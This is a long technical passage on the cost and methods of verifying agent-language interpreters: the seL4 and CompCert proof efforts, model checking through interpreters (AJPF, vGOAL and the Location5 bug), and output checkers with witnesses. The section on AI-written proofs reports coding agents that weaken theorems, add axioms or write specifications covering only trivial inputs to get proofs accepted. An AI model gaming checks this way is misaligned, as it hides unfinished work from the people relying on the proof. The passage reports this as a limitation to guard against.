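seL4 is written in C, while CompCert's compiler consists of Coq functions that never change data in place. This difference explains only part of the extra effort the table shows for seL4. The seL4 proof has two steps. The first connects an abstract specification, which states what each kernel call does, with an executable specification, which states how. The second connects the executable specification with the C code. According to Klein, the first step took 8 person-years and the second took less than 3, although the second also used some of the shared tools.

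Proving invariants took 80% of those 8 person-years, and matching the two specifications step by step took the other 20%. For the delivery robot's interpreter, the corresponding work would be finding the statement about the counters and showing that everything the interpreter does preserves it. That interpreter needed one invariant for its rule-firing loop, whereas seL4 needed more than 150, most of which depend on one another. One of them involves reply capabilities, which are tokens that let a program answer a waiting thread. If a reply capability for a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Every operation that creates or deletes a capability or wakes a thread could break this invariant, so the proof has to cover all of them.

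Distant parts of an agent interpreter also depend on each other. In the toolkit that Dennis and colleagues built, the software works out an agent's goals from its intentions instead of keeping a list of them. Each intention is a stack of rows that record, among other things, which goal each step serves. Applying a plan removes some rows from a stack and adds others. If it removes the last row that mentions a goal, the agent no longer has that goal. A proof would need an invariant that relates the rows to the goals in the semantics, and every operation that edits a stack would have to preserve it.

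Invariants also determine how much work it takes to change verified code. Klein's team could redo the proof with little effort after a local optimisation. A new kernel call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls took a day to design and code and less than a week to verify. But adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months of design and coding and another 1.5 to 2 person-years of verification, about a third of all the verification effort up to then. Most existing invariants needed only small adjustments, but the new code introduced many more, and the team had to prove that the whole kernel preserved them, not just the new part. Reply capabilities, also added late, broke several invariants because the kernel now created and deleted capabilities in the middle of other operations.

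Proofs about programs that never stop, such as a reasoning cycle, need extra work, but CakeML's developers found a way to limit that work. They added a clock to the semantics that drops by one at each function call and stops the program when it runs out. The compiled code counts down in step with the source program. The developers proved that if the source program runs out of time with a given clock, the compiled program does too. A program that runs forever will run out of time however high the clock is set, so its compiled version must also run forever. Someone verifying an agent interpreter could count reasoning cycles in the same way.

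### An estimate for an agent interpreter

By a rough calculation from these figures, verifying a 3,000-line interpreter would take about 1.5 person-years at CompCert's rate, almost 4 at the rate of the proof specific to seL4, and about 7 if seL4's shared tools are included. Heiser puts the cost of the seL4 verification project at $6 million, or roughly $240,000 per person-year. At that rate, verifying the interpreter would cost between about $360,000 and $1.7 million in 2009 prices.

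The calculation wrongly treats lines as comparable. One line of Python can filter a list of plans, which might take ten lines of C. The lower figure also applies only to an interpreter written from scratch in a proof assistant, and the agent's users would then have to switch to that interpreter.

For existing Python or Java code, the estimate depends first on a formal semantics of the host language. Researchers have formalised Java's semantics, memory model and bytecode in a proof assistant, but that work doesn't cover all the libraries an interpreter might call. It is also easy to get such a semantics wrong. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a semantics for a subset of Python. An early version computed the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, while Python gives −2. In another case, a definition of whitespace recognised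 only 4 of the 29 characters that Python treats as whitespace, which would matter to an agent interpreter that splits its input at whitespace. A proof based on either mistake could be valid and still describe a program that behaves differently from the real one.

Libraries raise the same problem on a larger scale. An interpreter may use separate libraries for parsing, matching terms and communication, and each needs either its own proof or an assumption about what it does. Connecting verified code to a host language takes a lot of work even without libraries. In CertrBPF, 10,800 of the interpreter's 16,000 lines of proof only connect the Coq function to its C translation, even though a tool had produced that translation in a form intended to suit the proof.

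The estimate also assumes that the verifiers may change the code. Klein reports about 200 changes to seL4's executable specification and 300 to its abstract specification during the first step. About half fixed bugs, and the others made the proof easier. Verifiers have less freedom to change an interpreter that people already use.

### What agent researchers have written about the effort

Yang and Holvoet write that proving the vGOAL interpreter correct would take "a huge effort", because it would require specifying preconditions and postconditions for thousands of lines of code. They also say that interpreters are rarely verified. They knew of one earlier discussion, which described such verification as important but requiring significant effort.

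Dennis and colleagues had not verified the Java code in their 2011 paper, and they judged that doing so would be a significant task. They had not proved their variant of GOAL equivalent to the published one either, but they believed that this "would not represent an insurmountable amount of work".

The second task is smaller because it compares two sets of rules on paper and involves no Java. In published GOAL, performing an action updates the beliefs and removes any achieved goals in a single step. In the version by Dennis and colleagues, the agent selects a plan for the action, puts the belief changes on a stack and works through them. A proof would have to match the single step in published GOAL with several steps in this version, and decide which GOAL state a half-finished update represents. The obvious choice is to treat it as the old state until the last change is complete.

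Yang and Holvoet's summary therefore represents the judgement about Java fairly but leaves out the more hopeful one. It would be worse to remember only the word "insurmountable" and conclude that Dennis and colleagues considered a proof of their Java code to be within reach, which they did not write. Neither paper gives a figure in person-years, and "huge" and "significant" are the opinions of people who had built interpreters.

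### Why so few people have tried

One explanation is that there are too many agent languages, each with too few users. Dennis and colleagues name about a dozen and call the number in use incredible. With their toolkit, they could write an interpreter for GOAL in about two weeks and one for a language called SAAPL in about one. Spending even 1.5 person-years proving the correctness of a program that took two weeks to write is hard to justify if few people will run it. C and WebAssembly have enough users to justify the effort.

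This is a strong argument against proving each interpreter separately, but a weaker one against proving something they share. The toolkit's general method for finding applicable plans was enough for every language Dennis and colleagues had implemented. A proof about that method would apply to all of them, and each new language would need only a proof of its own rules. Nobody seems to have tried this.

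Another obstacle is that a language's semantics can change, as Jason's have. Klein's figures suggest that updating a proof for a new built-in action might take days. Updating it for Jason's new failure handling would be more like adding interrupts to seL4, since every lemma about events would have to cover a new kind of event. But this obstacle mainly affects languages under active development. The core of AgentSpeak dates from 1996 and has had a precise semantics for many years, and it still has no verified interpreter fit for deployment.

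The existing interpreters remain unverified because they are written in Java and Python, but that doesn't explain why nobody has written a new one in Isabelle or Rocq and finished the proof, as the developers of CompCert and WasmRef-Isabelle did.

Researchers' interests probably explain more. In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) surveyed work on verifying agent systems and found that all of it asked whether a given agent program meets a given specification. Most of it used model checking, and the programs were small, such as a six-line contract negotiation between three agents. Dennis and colleagues chose model checking because it is automatic, whereas theorem proving usually needs experts and is often very costly. A research group can get results about an example from a model checker within the life of a project, but may work on a proof of an interpreter for years before getting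 any.

There is also little sign that the people who approve autonomous systems ask for verified interpreters. Certification schemes elsewhere do ask for evidence about software. One is Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Klein cites a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for one of its highest levels, which would come to $87 million for seL4, compared with the $6 million that the verification project cost. This comparison makes the proof look better than it should, because the $87 million is an estimate based on line count rather than an amount anyone paid. CompCert's website lists a 2018 paper on qualifying the compiler for use in embedded systems, so proofs of language tools can matter to assessors. No comparable effort seems to exist for an agent interpreter.

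Winikoff's examples from industry concern the behaviour of the whole system. In one steelmaking application, the agents did well in every test, but releasing the system for production would have required testing every steel recipe with every configuration of cooling boxes. A proof of the interpreter would not have removed that requirement. Winikoff also reports that the lack of good ways to gain assurance hinders adoption. If so, the shortage of users is partly a result of the missing assurance as well as a cause of it.

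### How much harm do software bugs cause?

Winikoff's more basic objection is that proofs of software address a small part of the danger. It rests on Donald MacKenzie's count of about 1,100 accidental computer-related deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90% of them, often because of poor interfaces or organisational failings. Physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused another 4%. Software bugs caused at most 3%, or 30 deaths. A radiation-therapy machine killed 2 of these people, and the other 28 died in 1991 when a Patriot missile system failed to intercept an incoming missile.

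Winikoff concludes that verification should cover people and organisations as well as code. The example of a waste-collecting robot in the same paper shows why. Winikoff proves informally that the robot's program always cleans up all the rubbish, but the proof depends on an unstated assumption that the robot's beliefs about the world are accurate. In tests, a robot that believed there was rubbish in an empty square kept trying to pick it up forever. A correct interpreter would still have run this endless loop, because it executes the program as written.

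However, the count is a weak guide to agent interpreters. It covers only deaths and ends four years before Rao published AgentSpeak, and Winikoff knew of no newer analysis. The 3% also depends almost entirely on the Patriot failure. Without it, the share would be about 0.2%, and a second failure of the same size would have raised it to about 5%. The share may also be low because engineers took great care over code that could kill people, in which case it would not justify taking less care.

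A further reply is that a mistake in an agent program affects the robots that run it, while a mistake in an interpreter can affect every program written in the language, including verified ones. The same is true of compilers, but popular compilers have many users who run into bugs and report them. An agent language with few users lacks that protection, which makes a proof more useful, although having few users also makes the proof harder to pay for.

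These points support Winikoff's call for a broader approach, but they do not show that interpreters can be ignored. A team with a fixed budget may still do better to spend it on the interface or the sensors first, and at what a full proof cost in 2009, most teams would.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

Language models have since sharply reduced the expert effort needed to write proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) asked models to write programs from Lean specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models could search Lean's mathematical library and correct their attempts. With up to 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks. Yao attributes the rarity of formal verification in production to the expert effort that earlier projects required.

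*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of proofs produced by a system called CoCo-Prover. The system keeps a graph of what remains to be proved, tries Lean's automatic methods first, and calls a language model only for what is left. It can also propose a helper lemma for several proofs to share. It proved all 161 tasks in the CLEVER benchmark for about $100 in model fees, or 62 cents each, and all 189 in the VERINA benchmark for about $80. Each task concerns a single function.

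An interpreter is more like the tasks in Vero, the hardest benchmark used to test CoCo-Prover, than like a single function. Vero's tasks come from whole code repositories with shared definitions and lemmas. CoCo-Prover solved 26 of the 43, while general-purpose coding agents solved at most 3. These results are a lower bound, because they come from particular models limited to $30 per problem, and models keep improving. But the difference between results on single functions and on repositories matches Klein's experience. Yao and colleagues observe that most proof obligations are routine, but a few require a fact found in neither the program nor the specification, such as the right loop invariant. Those few often decide whether the whole proof succeeds.

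AI can also write proofs about Python. Zhai and colleagues used K, a framework in which one definition of a language is used both to run programs and to prove things about them. They took their tasks from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. When the model had to write its own semantics of Python, 14% of its results passed an audit by another AI system. The figure was 23% with a ready-made semantics, and 59% with written guidance from experts as well. After further repairs, all 164 passed. Other conditions also changed along the way, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of each aid. Still, much of the success depended on a semantics and procedures that people had spent time correcting, and HumanEval's functions are far smaller than an interpreter.

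These results considerably weaken the argument that a full proof costs too much. Most of the person-years in the earlier estimate were for proofs, and a model can now write many of those for less than a dollar each. The remaining work is to define formal semantics for the agent language and the host language, and to find any invariants the models miss.

### Why the specification is still a separate task

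A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but it does not check that the theorem is the one people need. For example, it would accept a valid proof that the interpreter's result always contains the beliefs and obeys the rules. That theorem sounds right but leaves out minimality, so it also holds for an interpreter that grants unsupported permissions. A model could also make its task easier by proving the right theorem only for programs with a single rule.

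Models do take such shortcuts. Yao and colleagues saw coding agents get past hard problems by adding an axiom or weakening the theorem. Zhai and colleagues asked models to specify simple loops, and some of the specifications covered only inputs of zero or less, for which the loop does nothing. They also prepared 12 pairs of programs, with a hidden defect in one member of each pair, and all 24 programs passed the proof checker. In one of the defective programs, an extra rule skipped the faulty code and produced the specified answer. An AI auditor found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound programs, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 76%.

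An interpreter has an advantage here over an agent program, because its specification is the semantics of the language, which people can write once and examine in public. A specification for an agent program is often harder to state. Winikoff's waste robot should clean up everything, but it cannot do so if a path is blocked. Winikoff therefore tries a weaker requirement:

$$(I \wedge \exists A.\,[A]G) \Rightarrow [P]G$$

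Here I describes the starting situation, G is the goal, P is the robot's program, and [A]G means that G must hold after the sequence of actions A. The formula means that if some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, the program must achieve it. Even this is wrong, because if a prize lies behind one of two doors and the robot may open only one, some action wins the prize but the robot cannot know which. The semantics of a language avoids this difficulty because it only has to define what the interpreter may do next.

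Somebody still has to get that definition right. Yuan formalised in Isabelle the instruction set of an interpreter used by the blockchain platform Solana, and tested an executable version of the definition against the original interpreter. Testing can reveal where a definition and an existing program differ, but people have to decide which is wrong.

In the seL4 project, the abstract specification took about four person-months, a small fraction of the total work. If proofs took little effort, the specification would account for a much larger share. It was unfinished when the proof began, and Klein's team later made 300 changes to it in discussion with the kernel's designers. An AI prover with permission to edit the specification could remove an awkward condition just as easily as correct a mistake, so a person has to review each change.

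## Model checking an agent program through its interpreter

Model checking can include an interpreter's code without a proof that the code is correct. A program model checker runs the real code and explores all its executions. If the code is an interpreter with an agent program loaded into it, the search follows the steps the interpreter actually takes, including any wrong ones. In ordinary model checking, by contrast, an engineer describes a system in the checker's modelling language, and the tool explores every state the description can reach. This does not involve the interpreter, so its bugs have no effect on the result.

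### How the MCAPL framework works

Dennis and colleagues built the first general framework of this kind, called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). It combines the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), the Java toolkit for building interpreters described earlier, with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF extends Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs, so that users can check statements about an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

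The user supplies an agent program, a property and an environment, which is Java code that stands in for the outside world. For the delivery robot, the environment could be a small class that tells the robot which bays are free and sometimes lets another vehicle take one. The property could be that whenever the robot has permission to enter bay 1, it believes that bay 1 is free:

$$\Box\,\big(\mathbf{B}(\text{robot},\ \text{may\_move(bay1)}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}(\text{robot},\ \text{free(bay1)})\big)$$

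The box means "at every moment" and B means "believes". AIL agents can derive beliefs from rules like the robot's, so a derived permission counts as a belief here.

JPF has its own Java virtual machine, which can save the state of a running program and return to it later. When several things could happen next, such as either of two agents acting first, JPF follows one possibility and then goes back to try the others. It abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already seen. In the robot's case, another vehicle takes bay 1 before the robot sets off on one path, and the bay stays free on a second. JPF executes the interpreter's code for matching terms, choosing plans and updating beliefs on both paths.

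A controller lets an agent take one reasoning step, normally a full reasoning cycle, and then tests the property. AJPF represents the property as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs, and advances it along with the program. To check whether the robot believes `free(bay1)`, AJPF calls the interpreter's own method for checking beliefs. If some run breaks the property, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds.

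Without guidance from developers, JPF would spend most of its time on irrelevant differences between Java states. Developers mark some stretches of code as atomic, so that JPF does not branch inside them, and mark variables that JPF should ignore when it compares two states, such as counters that only collect statistics. Both kinds of marking depend on the developer's judgement. If an ignored variable does affect the agent's decisions, JPF may treat a new state as one it has already visited and never explore what follows from it.

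### What a pass establishes

A successful check shows that this agent program has this property when it runs on this interpreter in this modelled environment. If the programmer adds a plan, someone has to run the check again, whereas a full proof of the interpreter would already cover the new program.

The result applies most directly when the robot runs the same AIL-based interpreter that AJPF checked. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) count it as a benefit of AJPF that it checks the code the agent will run in operation. Even then, the robot runs the code on an ordinary Java virtual machine, not JPF's special one.

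Many developers will want to use a language's standard interpreter, which Dennis, Fisher and Webster concede in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* is often faster, easier to use and more up to date than the AIL version. They liken the choice between the two to a choice between C compilers, since both should follow the same semantics. But nobody has proved that they do, and for GOAL, as noted earlier, the AIL interpreter follows a variant of the published rules. Passing a check on the AIL interpreter is therefore only indirect evidence about an agent that runs on the standard one.

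The result also depends on how the environment is modelled. If the Java class never lets another vehicle take a bay, the check doesn't cover how the robot responds when that happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) reduces this dependence by working out which perceptions an agent could receive and having the model checker try every combination. This enlarges the state space, but the result no longer depends on a guess about how the world behaves.

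They also try to show only that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which is a weaker property than nothing bad ever happening. A robot whose sensor wrongly reports an empty bay could pass this check and still hit a vehicle. They accept this limitation and leave the sensors and motors to a separate analysis. The weaker property is a sensible choice for judging an interpreter, because the interpreter works only from the beliefs it receives.

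### Which interpreter bugs would it find?

AJPF would catch the fault in the first section's interpreter, which reuses the previous cycle's result and so keeps stale permissions. On the path where the vehicle arrives between two cycles, the robot has `may_move(bay1)` without `free(bay1)`, which violates the property above. The engineer would see the run that led to this state and could trace the fault to the interpreter, since the agent program itself is sound.

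JPF can find the fault only if the environment lets a bay fill up between cycles, someone has thought of a property that the fault breaks, and JPF treats the stored result as part of the state. A developer might well mark the stored result as a variable to ignore, because it looks like an optimisation. JPF could then fail to distinguish a robot that has just loaded a parcel while both bays are full from one that has the same beliefs and an old permission for bay 1.

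AJPF can also find a fault that a simulation proof allows. Suppose the property to check is that the robot eventually believes it has delivered its parcel. The interpreter described earlier, which freezes after loading its program, would fail this check because AJPF also tests properties when a run ends.

Model checking a program through its interpreter does not reveal interpreter bugs that the program never triggers. For example, the counter-based interpreter in the second section never fires a rule that lists the same condition twice. Neither of the delivery robot's rules repeats a condition, so every property of the robot could pass on that interpreter. The bug would affect only programs with a rule such as `holding and holding → may_signal`.

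AJPF misses faults that appear and disappear between its checks. For example, if it checks only at the end of each cycle, it will not detect that the interpreter deleted a belief by mistake and restored it before the cycle ended. Developers can check after every semantic rule instead, but the search then takes longer. AJPF also cannot detect faults in communication between machines, because it can only check a single program on a single machine. Checking a fleet of robots therefore requires replacing the network with a model of it.

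### The price of running the real code

Setting up the method for a new language takes little work. Dennis and colleagues needed one to two weeks for their SAAPL and GOAL interpreters, far less than the person-years described in the previous section. The main burden is the computer time needed later for model checking.

For their measurements, Dennis and colleagues used an example that earlier researchers had checked in other ways. Two robots, notionally on Mars, clear garbage from a grid of 25 squares. The first finds the garbage and carries it to the second, which burns it. The property to be checked is that the first robot will at some point intend to continue its search while believing that it is checking the squares.

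| Method | States explored | Time | Average time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, on a translation of the agent program | 333,413 | 65 seconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| JPF, in the earlier work | 236,946 | 18 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 1.4 seconds |

SPIN is a long-established model checker that turns a model into a C program and runs it. It was about 500 times faster than AJPF overall and, by the averages in the last column, about 7,000 times faster per state. AJPF is slow because each step from one state to the next may involve a great many Java instructions, and JPF's virtual machine has to process them all.

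This is not a controlled comparison, because the first two rows come from work published in 2003 and 2006, the agents ran in a different language, and JPF had changed in the meantime. But these differences are too small to explain a factor of 500, and Dennis and colleagues themselves called SPIN "vastly superior" in efficiency. They also found that the number of states grew exponentially as they added agents to their auction and contract examples.

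SPIN was fast, but it explored a translation of the agent program into its own modelling language and left out the interpreter, so a bug in the interpreter could not have affected the result. In much of the later work, researchers try to get closer to SPIN's speed while still including the interpreter in the check.

### Faster ways to explore the same states

*Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter* (Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk, 2010) describes a model checker that does without JPF and is built directly on top of the interpreter for GOAL. The interpreter generates the states, and the checker tracks which ones it has visited and whether the property still holds. JPF, by contrast, has to simulate a Java machine underneath the interpreter. The new checker was significantly faster than both AIL with JPF and a checker based on Maude, a tool that executes and explores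 systems of rewriting rules.

It achieved this without any technique for reducing the number of states. Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012), in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, added slicing, which removes parts of the program that cannot affect the property, and partial order reduction, which avoids exploring several orderings of events when one is enough. But the evidence for the original checker is narrow. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL*, the comparison used a single agent that stacks blocks, with no uncertainty about what its actions would do, and the checker had only ever handled one agent at a time.

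In the two-stage method of Dennis, Fisher and Webster, AJPF only runs the interpreter and records the states and the transitions between them. Another model checker then tests the properties on that record. The interpreter's code still determines every transition. They tried this with SPIN on an agent that coordinates four satellites. For the simplest property, AJPF alone took 11 minutes 20 seconds, and the two-stage check took 11 minutes 21 seconds, including 4 seconds for SPIN.

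Nearly all the time goes into running the interpreter, so a faster checker at the end saves almost nothing on a single property. Engineers save time when they generate the record once and test many properties on it. SPIN also handled a sixth, more complicated property, for which AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the automaton. Dennis and colleagues add that SPIN's code for temporal logic has had many more years of scrutiny than their own. But a certification authority might have to assess both tools, and perhaps their combination.

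Exporting the states also makes it possible to ask new kinds of question, such as how likely an event is, which the model checker PRISM can calculate. In one example, an unmanned aircraft has a radar that detects an approaching aircraft 90% of the time. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the unmanned aircraft takes evasive action whenever a collision is possible. This result was easy to predict, which made it a useful test of the translation.

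Doan and colleagues object to AIL on different grounds. They consider it harder to capture a language's semantics faithfully by rebuilding its interpreter from a Java library than by writing its decision strategy as a short set of rules. They therefore use Maude to check the translated Jason and 3APL programs described earlier. In preliminary experiments, checking with Maude took significantly less time than with AIL. However, their proof of the translation covers the semantics of Jason, and the check never runs the Jason interpreter that an engineer would install on a robot.

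vGOAL's designers took a middle course. Their translator calls the same decision-making code as the vGOAL interpreter to work out which states can follow which. It then passes the result to NuSMV, an established model checker, or to Storm, which handles probabilities. They tested it on three warehouse robots. With one delivery per robot, the smallest model had 1,799 states. The translator built it in 90 seconds, and NuSMV checked it in under 2. With three deliveries per robot, the model had 45,743 states and took almost 7 hours to build and 24 minutes to check. Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, later made the building step faster by storing transitions they had already computed, but it still took most of the time.

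That kind of storage saves time by assuming that the same state always leads to the same decisions. A vGOAL state contains only each agent's beliefs and current goal. If the vGOAL interpreter had the stale-permission bug, its decisions would also depend on the previous cycle's result, which is not in the state. Suppose the robot has a parcel and both bays are full, and the translator first reaches this state by a path on which the robot never had permission for bay 1. The translator stores "no move" for that state and reuses that answer. The model would be safe, but the running robot could still drive into an occupied bay. JPF would distinguish states that differ in the previous cycle's result, unless a developer had told it to ignore that result.

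### The disagreement about Location5

The real fault in vGOAL lay in code that the interpreter and the model checker did not share. The two tools differed on when the next state begins, and Yang and Holvoet trace this difference to the code around a function that both tools use. That function takes the current state and returns, for each robot, the actions it may perform and the situations that could result.

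The model checker builds each next state by combining these results, with one finished outcome for each robot. If two robots are moving and each move can succeed or fail, there are four possible next states, and both robots have finished in all of them. The interpreter, however, sent the commands to the robots and then waited in a loop only until one robot reported an outcome that the function had predicted. It then made new decisions. It could therefore act when Robot2 had arrived and Robot1 was still on its way, a state that the model did not contain.

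The shared destination in the first section's example is Location5. Robot1, which has priority if both ask at once, travels there through Location2, and Robot2 travels through Location4. Suppose Robot2 has the quicker journey:

| Event | Original interpreter | Model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots set off | Sends Robot1 to Location2 and Robot2 to Location4 | Makes the same decision |
| Robot2 reaches Location4 | Starts a new state and gives Location5 to Robot2 | Stays in the old state |
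| Robot1 reaches Location2 | Location5 is no longer available | Starts a new state in which both ask, and gives Location5 to Robot1 |

Nothing was wrong with the agent program or with NuSMV.

The disagreement existed despite a proof. *Model Checking of vGOAL* includes a theorem that the generated model is equivalent to the semantics of vGOAL, in the strong sense that each can match every step of the other. But the semantics defines a step as a change from one state to another through the actions of one or more agents, and both tools could fit that definition. The proof assumes that the semantics and the translator use the same notion of a step, and it does not cover the loop in which the interpreter waits for robots. In their other 2025 paper, on efficient model checking, Yang and Holvoet say that shared state-update code makes the model reflect a program's exact execution behaviour. For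 the interpreter, they cite a 2023 description that predates the repair, but their claim is true only if the interpreter also waits for every robot.

### The repair and what it cost

Yang and Holvoet added a condition to the waiting loop, so the interpreter makes new decisions only when every robot has reported a predicted outcome.

They rejected the alternative of changing the model checker because it would add states. With three robots moving, any one, any two or all three might finish next, so the checker would have seven cases instead of the one it has now. The number of cases roughly doubles with each extra robot. The model would also have to record which robots were still travelling.

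To see how much splitting long journeys would help, they took a warehouse with three robots and divided one large area of the map into nine smaller ones, which turned nine of the eleven routes into chains of short moves. They then compared the longest run of the system before and after:

| | Long moves | Short moves |
|---|---|---|
| Movement time, in units of one short move | 26 | 17 |
| States in the model | 1,186 | 2,635 |
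| Model-checking time | 40.88 seconds | 218.84 seconds |

Splitting the moves cut movement time by about a third. Yang and Holvoet consider three extra minutes of checking acceptable, since engineers check the model only once and the robots save time on every run. Their argument is convincing for this warehouse. They also expect the number of states to grow only linearly as moves get shorter, but one comparison is not enough evidence for that. Checking time rose more than fivefold while the number of states only a little more than doubled. A similar increase would be much harder to accept for a model that already takes 7 hours to build.

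The table also doesn't show how much time the robots lost when the repair made the interpreter wait, because both columns are for the repaired interpreter. They show only how much time splitting the moves recovers. A fair test would include the original interpreter, which never made a fast robot wait for a slow one. The movement times are calculated from runs of the model, not measured on robots in a warehouse.

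The repair has another consequence, which Yang and Holvoet do not discuss. A real robot might get stuck in a doorway and report neither success nor failure. The repaired interpreter, as they describe it, would then wait forever, and the other robots would stand still, whereas the original interpreter would have let them carry on. A check that all deliveries eventually arrive could still pass, because every action in the model ends in one of the predicted outcomes.

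### Errors that shared code hides

Since the repair, the interpreter and the model checker agree about Location5. Because they share the code that updates states, they should also agree on any result that code computes, even if it is wrong.

Sometimes a wrong decision still shows up because it breaks a checked property, as the stale permission did in AJPF. But the shared code may also help decide whether the property holds. In the vGOAL warehouse, a robot is safe if its battery is at an acceptable level. Two rules derive the fact `safe1`, one from `battery(1)` and one from `battery(2)`, and NuSMV checks that `safe1` is true in every state. For each state, the translator computes a minimal model with the same code as the interpreter and labels the state with the resulting facts. NuSMV reads these labels and does not apply the rules itself.

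Suppose this code had a matching error and treated every battery level as `battery(1)`. A robot with an empty battery would then have `safe1` in its label. NuSMV would report that the system was safe, and the interpreter would make the same mistake when the robot was running. Comparing the two tools would not reveal the error because their results would match.

AJPF has a similar weakness because it uses the interpreter to determine what the agent believes. If the interpreter wrongly matches `free(bay1)` with `free(bay2)`, the robot may drive to bay 1 when only bay 2 is free, and AJPF will get the same wrong answer when it checks whether the robot believed bay 1 was free. An engineer can avoid this by writing the property about the environment instead of the agent's beliefs, as long as testing it does not use the faulty matching code. In general, exposing such an error requires a calculation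 that does not depend on the shared code, such as the SAT check built into vGOAL's interpreter.

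## Checking outputs: how the method works and what it can guarantee

Output checking uses an independent calculation to test whether the interpreter's result is correct. This calculation does not have to repeat everything the interpreter did, and testing a result is often much easier than producing it. Each check covers one result, before the robot acts on it, whereas a full proof covers every result in advance.

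### Results, witnesses and checkers

Some results are hard to check on their own. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that also return a witness, which is extra information that makes the result easy to check. The program takes an input x and returns a result y and a witness w. A small separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects the result. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms that work this way.

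Suppose a warehouse has four robots and four bays, each bay holds one robot, and we want as many robots as possible to unload at once. Robots A, B and C fit only into bays 1 and 2. Robot D fits only into bays 2, 3 and 4. A program outputs three as the maximum number of robots, with the pairs A–1, B–2 and D–3. We can easily check that these pairs are allowed and that no robot or bay appears twice, but it is harder to check that no better assignment exists, and a large warehouse has far too many assignments to try them all.

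The witness for this is a list of three items: bay 1, bay 2 and robot D. Every allowed pair includes at least one of them. An assignment can use each item only once, so it cannot contain more than three pairs. The checker only has to count the items on the list and go through the allowed pairs once to confirm that each pair includes a listed item.

This is a case of the maximum matching problem, which means finding as many pairs as possible in a network. The problem is harder when any two members might be partners, for example when robots team up to lift heavy loads. Three robots that can all work with each other still form only one pair, so the witness also needs labels for groups like this. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, the program that solves the general problem has 280 lines and its checker has 26. Proving that a suitable witness always exists is difficult, but users of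 the checker don't need that proof. They only need to know that a witness, once found, shows that no larger set of pairs is possible.

### The theorem about the checker

Let φ(x) mean that x is a legal input, and ψ(x, y) that y is a correct result for x. The theorem to prove is:

$$\varphi(x) \;\wedge\; C(x,y,w) \;\Longrightarrow\; \psi(x,y)$$

If the input is legal and the checker accepts, the result is correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) divides the proof into a mathematical part and a part about code. The mathematical part shows that a witness with certain properties guarantees a correct result, as in the argument about the three items. The code part shows that the checker always halts on legal inputs and accepts exactly when the witness has those properties.

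The theorem covers every possible y and w, so any result that the checker accepts is correct, even if the main program contains bugs, relies on an unproved shortcut or guesses. This means nobody has to prove anything about the main program, and its developers can rewrite it without changing the proof.

The condition φ(x) is easy to overlook. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. To show that 7 is missing, it can return two neighbouring entries, 5 and 9. A checker can quickly confirm that they are neighbours, but this proves 7 is missing only if the list is sorted, and testing that would take longer than the search. The corresponding condition in vGOAL, that a legal program has no recursion through negation, is less of a problem because a tool can test it once, when the program loads.

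Not every witness is useful. If an interpreter supplied a complete log of its run, a checker could replay the log, but concluding that the result is correct would require a proof that such runs always give correct results, which amounts to verifying the interpreter. A checker could instead test ψ directly without a witness, but it might then have to solve the whole problem itself. McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program can supply some witness with little loss of speed. However, their general construction puts a complete correctness proof of the program into the witness, so it doesn't help anyone who lacks such a proof.

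Even a short checker can be wrong, although Mehlhorn, one of LEDA's creators, used to say that checkers were simple enough to assume correct. While formalising LEDA's matching checker, Alkassar and colleagues found that it never tested whether the pairs in the result were allowed. In the warehouse, a faulty program could return A–3, B–2 and D–4 with the same witness as before. No robot or bay appears twice, the witness still covers every allowed pair, and there are still three pairs. A checker with LEDA's mistake would accept this result, and robot A would go to bay 3, which it does not fit.

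Alkassar and colleagues then verified C versions of three checkers, including this one. Together the checkers have 292 lines of C, and verifying them took about 6.7 lines of annotations and proof per line of code. That ratio is no better than CompCert's, so the reduction in work comes almost entirely from having so little code to verify.

A checker also needs its own copy of the input, taken directly from the component that maintains the beliefs. If the interpreter with stale permissions supplied the checker's starting facts, the checker would find no error.

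### Checking each compilation

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman applied the same idea to compilers in *Translation Validation* (1998). They objected to verifying the compiler itself because even a minor revision means redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving the compiler. They proposed checking each compilation instead. A separate analyser reads the source and compiled programs and looks for a proof that they correspond, so the compiler does not have to supply a witness. If the analyser finds a proof, a very simple proof checker confirms it. Otherwise, the analyser produces a scenario in which the compiled program behaves differently from the source.

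The compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. Each SIGNAL step becomes one pass through a loop in C. Partway through a pass, some variables have new values while others still have old ones, so the analyser compares the two programs only at one point in the loop, where all the variables should agree. Checking an agent interpreter also requires choosing such a point. The disagreement about Location5 arose because vGOAL's two tools used different criteria for when a state was complete.

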